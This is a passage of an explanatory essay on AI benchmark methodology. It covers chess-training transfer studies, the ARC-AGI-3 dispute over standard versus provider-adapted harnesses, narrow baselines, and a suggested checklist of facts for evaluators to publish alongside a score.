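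The order of the training supports this reading. In the first stage, the model imitated chess writing, including models' reasoning from arena games. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded good moves. When Liu and colleagues replaced the second stage with mathematics practice, the logic score still reached 42.4, compared with 28.0 for mathematics practice without the first stage. The first stage evidently prepared the model for the improvement, but the experiment had no control that imitated equally long reasoning about another subject.

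The researchers also ran these tests with Qwen3-8B's built-in reasoning mode switched off, because they had trained the chess version that way. Chess training may therefore have brought back a way of working that the original model already had with reasoning switched on. In that case, the original model's logic score of 25.9 understated its ability, much as GPT-4.1's puzzle score with the list of legal moves understated its ability. Testing the original model with reasoning switched on would help settle this.

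In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on the reverse question, whether general reasoning helps a model learn chess. They used reinforcement learning to train three general models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. In one version, the reward for each move was the winning chance that DeepMind's chess-only network assigned to it. This usually worked better than rewarding only the right answer, but every model stopped improving when it was solving 25% to 30% of the puzzles. DeepMind's network is far smaller and solves nearly all such puzzles.

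In another experiment, the researchers trained two of the models to imitate 1,000 examples of chess reasoning by o3, then applied reinforcement learning. The models wrote much fuller analyses, but neither finished with a better puzzle score, and one finished with a worse one. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little chess in pretraining, and that reinforcement learning can strengthen knowledge but not supply it. Instruction-trained versions of the models scored only 52% to 54% when choosing the better of two moves, where guessing would score 50%.

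Another of their checks is harder to interpret. The models received a position and up to five moves and had to write the resulting position in FEN, and all scored 0.0%. If the whole FEN string had to match, a model that placed every piece correctly but miscounted the half-moves would also have failed. Their 30% limit also isn't a ceiling for models of this size, since the similarly sized C1-4B later reached 48.1%, though on a different set of puzzles and after training on about 40 times as many written explanations.

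The two studies' findings are consistent if habits of reasoning transfer more easily than knowledge. The clues of a logic puzzle contain everything a solver needs, so careful checking helps a lot. A chess puzzle also requires knowledge that isn't in the prompt, and careful analysis can't replace it. This explanation is tentative because Hwang and colleagues report no results from outside chess and Liu and colleagues trained only small models. But neither study gives much reason to treat a chess score as a measure of general planning ability.

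### The model or the whole system

An evaluator also has to decide whether a score belongs to the model or to the tools and setup around it. Nobody would credit a language model with Stockfish's moves, but most cases are less obvious. The largest recent dispute over such a case concerned ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation that is unrelated to chess. It consists of small two-dimensional games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026 on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one.

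ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines the two setups, which differ in what the model retains. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had raised the issue in July. The original test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much output. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

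By September, ARC Prize was publishing both kinds of result. According to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on the standard setup and 98.0% on the adapted one with low reasoning effort, and 62.7% and 98.6% with maximum effort. The difference would probably be smaller in chess, because a chess position contains nearly everything a player needs to choose the next move. A player who is still discovering a game's rules loses what they have learned if they forget their earlier thoughts.

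The choice of setup can reverse a ranking. On the standard setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3%. But ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without naming the setup, puts GPT-6.2 Astra ahead by 100% to 97.7%. It also shows OpenAI's models rising from 7.8% in July to 99.95% in September. Part of that rise comes from the change of setup, since GPT-6 Astra's best score on the standard setup was 62.7%.

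To check whether a score reflects a model's ability, evaluators can give the same equipment to a much weaker model. A random player that can ask Stockfish for every move will play like Stockfish, so the result doesn't measure the player's ability. Memory of a model's own reasoning doesn't equalize players this way. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar help in OpenAI's experiment and still solved far less than GPT-6 Astra, although the two scores come from different sets of games. The adapted score therefore does reflect the model's ability.

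Code is an intermediate case. In another ARC Prize experiment, GPT-6 Astra could run its own programs. In a maze game, it wrote one to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict where patrols would move. Like the chess program that ChatGPT wrote for itself, these programs may have done much of the planning during play. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter.

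The relevant score depends on the question. A company choosing a model for its own product should look at the score from the setup it will use. A researcher comparing how models perform under identical conditions needs the score from the standard setup. Someone judging what a person could do with a model needs the score from the best available setup, including any tools that person could add.

### When narrowness matters

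Many users have no reason to mind if a skill is narrow. Someone who wants good chess moves is better served by a specialist that finds them than by a general reasoner that doesn't. Human expertise is narrow too, and nobody calls a grandmaster's chess skill fake because it doesn't make them good at running a hospital. On this view, the original suspicion about GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct mattered only because a secret engine would have been dishonest, and chess skill from ordinary training on chess games would not be a defect.

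This is right about chess as a product, but it doesn't help someone who uses the score to forecast what a model will do next year or to decide whether it is safe to release. Those judgements depend on how far the skill extends. We know from long experience roughly what else to expect from a person who is good at chess, including, at least, that they know which moves are legal. No human player closely resembles the chess-trained Qwen3-8B, which could outplay GPT-4.1 when given a list of legal moves but often couldn't find a legal move without one.

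A little arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose chess and planning scores correlate across general models with coefficient *r*. If a model's chess score is *z* standard deviations above average, the best linear prediction for its planning is

predicted planning score = *r* × *z*

If the correlation (*r*) between chess and planning scores among general models were 0.7, an invented figure, a model two standard deviations above average at chess should be about 1.4 standard deviations above average at planning. That correlation no longer applies if the developer trained the model specially for chess. Among models with such training, *r* might be only 0.1, which would lower the prediction to 0.2 standard deviations. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the model was trained this way.

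Something like this may have happened with ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 5 raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2% in July 2026, and ARC Prize attributed the gain to stronger logical reasoning. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* also describes results from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and roughly tied with two other models. Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

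Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain, and we can't determine from the Witness results what the training data contained, so Ning's explanation is a guess. Still, a forecast of general problem-solving based only on the ARC-AGI-3 scores would have predicted a bigger improvement on Witness.

In safety evaluations, underrating a model can do more harm than overrating it. A company that overrates a model's planning may buy a disappointing product. But if a tester concludes that a model can't do something dangerous when it failed because of the prompt, someone else may later find a better prompt, as Dynomight did for GPT-4o's chess. A low score is therefore reassuring only if testers have seriously tried to raise it.

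### What to report with a score

Both mistakes become harder to make if an evaluator publishes a few facts next to the score. Readers need to know what help the model had, whether it had trained for that kind of task, how it did on altered versions, and what a narrow program scores. For GPT-4.1 on the ChessArena puzzles, the entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Help and tools | Position in FEN, with or without a list of legal moves; no tools reported |
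| Limits | 4,096 tokens per answer |
| Score | 7.2% with the list, 15.9% without |
| Task-specific training | Unknown; the puzzles come from a public database |
| Altered versions | None reported |
| Narrow baseline | Maia-1100 74.6%, random player 0.7% |

Neither of the two scores should be taken as the limit of GPT-4.1's ability. Maia, a program with no general abilities, does much better, so even a score of 70% wouldn't be good evidence of broad planning. The entry for altered versions is blank, so the next tester could try those.

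A narrow baseline is just as useful outside chess. ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, uses static visual puzzles. According to Faisal, a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 competition. Thinking Machines' general model Inkling scored 36.5% in ARC Prize's own testing. The two sets of puzzles differ, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but the small network's result shows that a score in the thirties doesn't require broad ability.

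Several evaluators already report parts of this. Liu and colleagues give results with and without the list, along with results for the random player and Maia. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize reports record scores only on puzzles it keeps partly or fully private. This limits the effect of memorized answers, although it can't prevent training on similar puzzles. ARC Prize has promised to label both setups for ARC-AGI-3, and it publishes the cost of each run.

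Epoch AI publishes the exact prompt, token budget and a human baseline for its chess puzzles, and describes the broader significance of chess as low. The outside auditors asked it to count answers that ran out of tokens or hit a content filter separately from wrong moves. They had also found that token budgets varied within a single recorded version of the test. Epoch AI now keeps a public list of changes, but it can no longer tell which version of Stockfish it used to create the puzzles. A score from a small chess-only network would be easy to add.

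Training is the hardest item to fill in because evaluators usually depend on the developer to disclose it. They can at least record whether the test's format was public before the model's training ended. Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model whose training ended after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. A developer could say whether it had trained on that kind of task without revealing the data, as OpenAI did when it disclosed the rating threshold for the chess games in GPT-4's training data.

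Altered versions also lose their value once developers can train on them. An evaluator who publishes 500 positions with a new chess rule should expect later models to have been trained on that rule. It would be safer to publish the program that generates the positions, keep the rule private until the test is over, and use a different rule next time.
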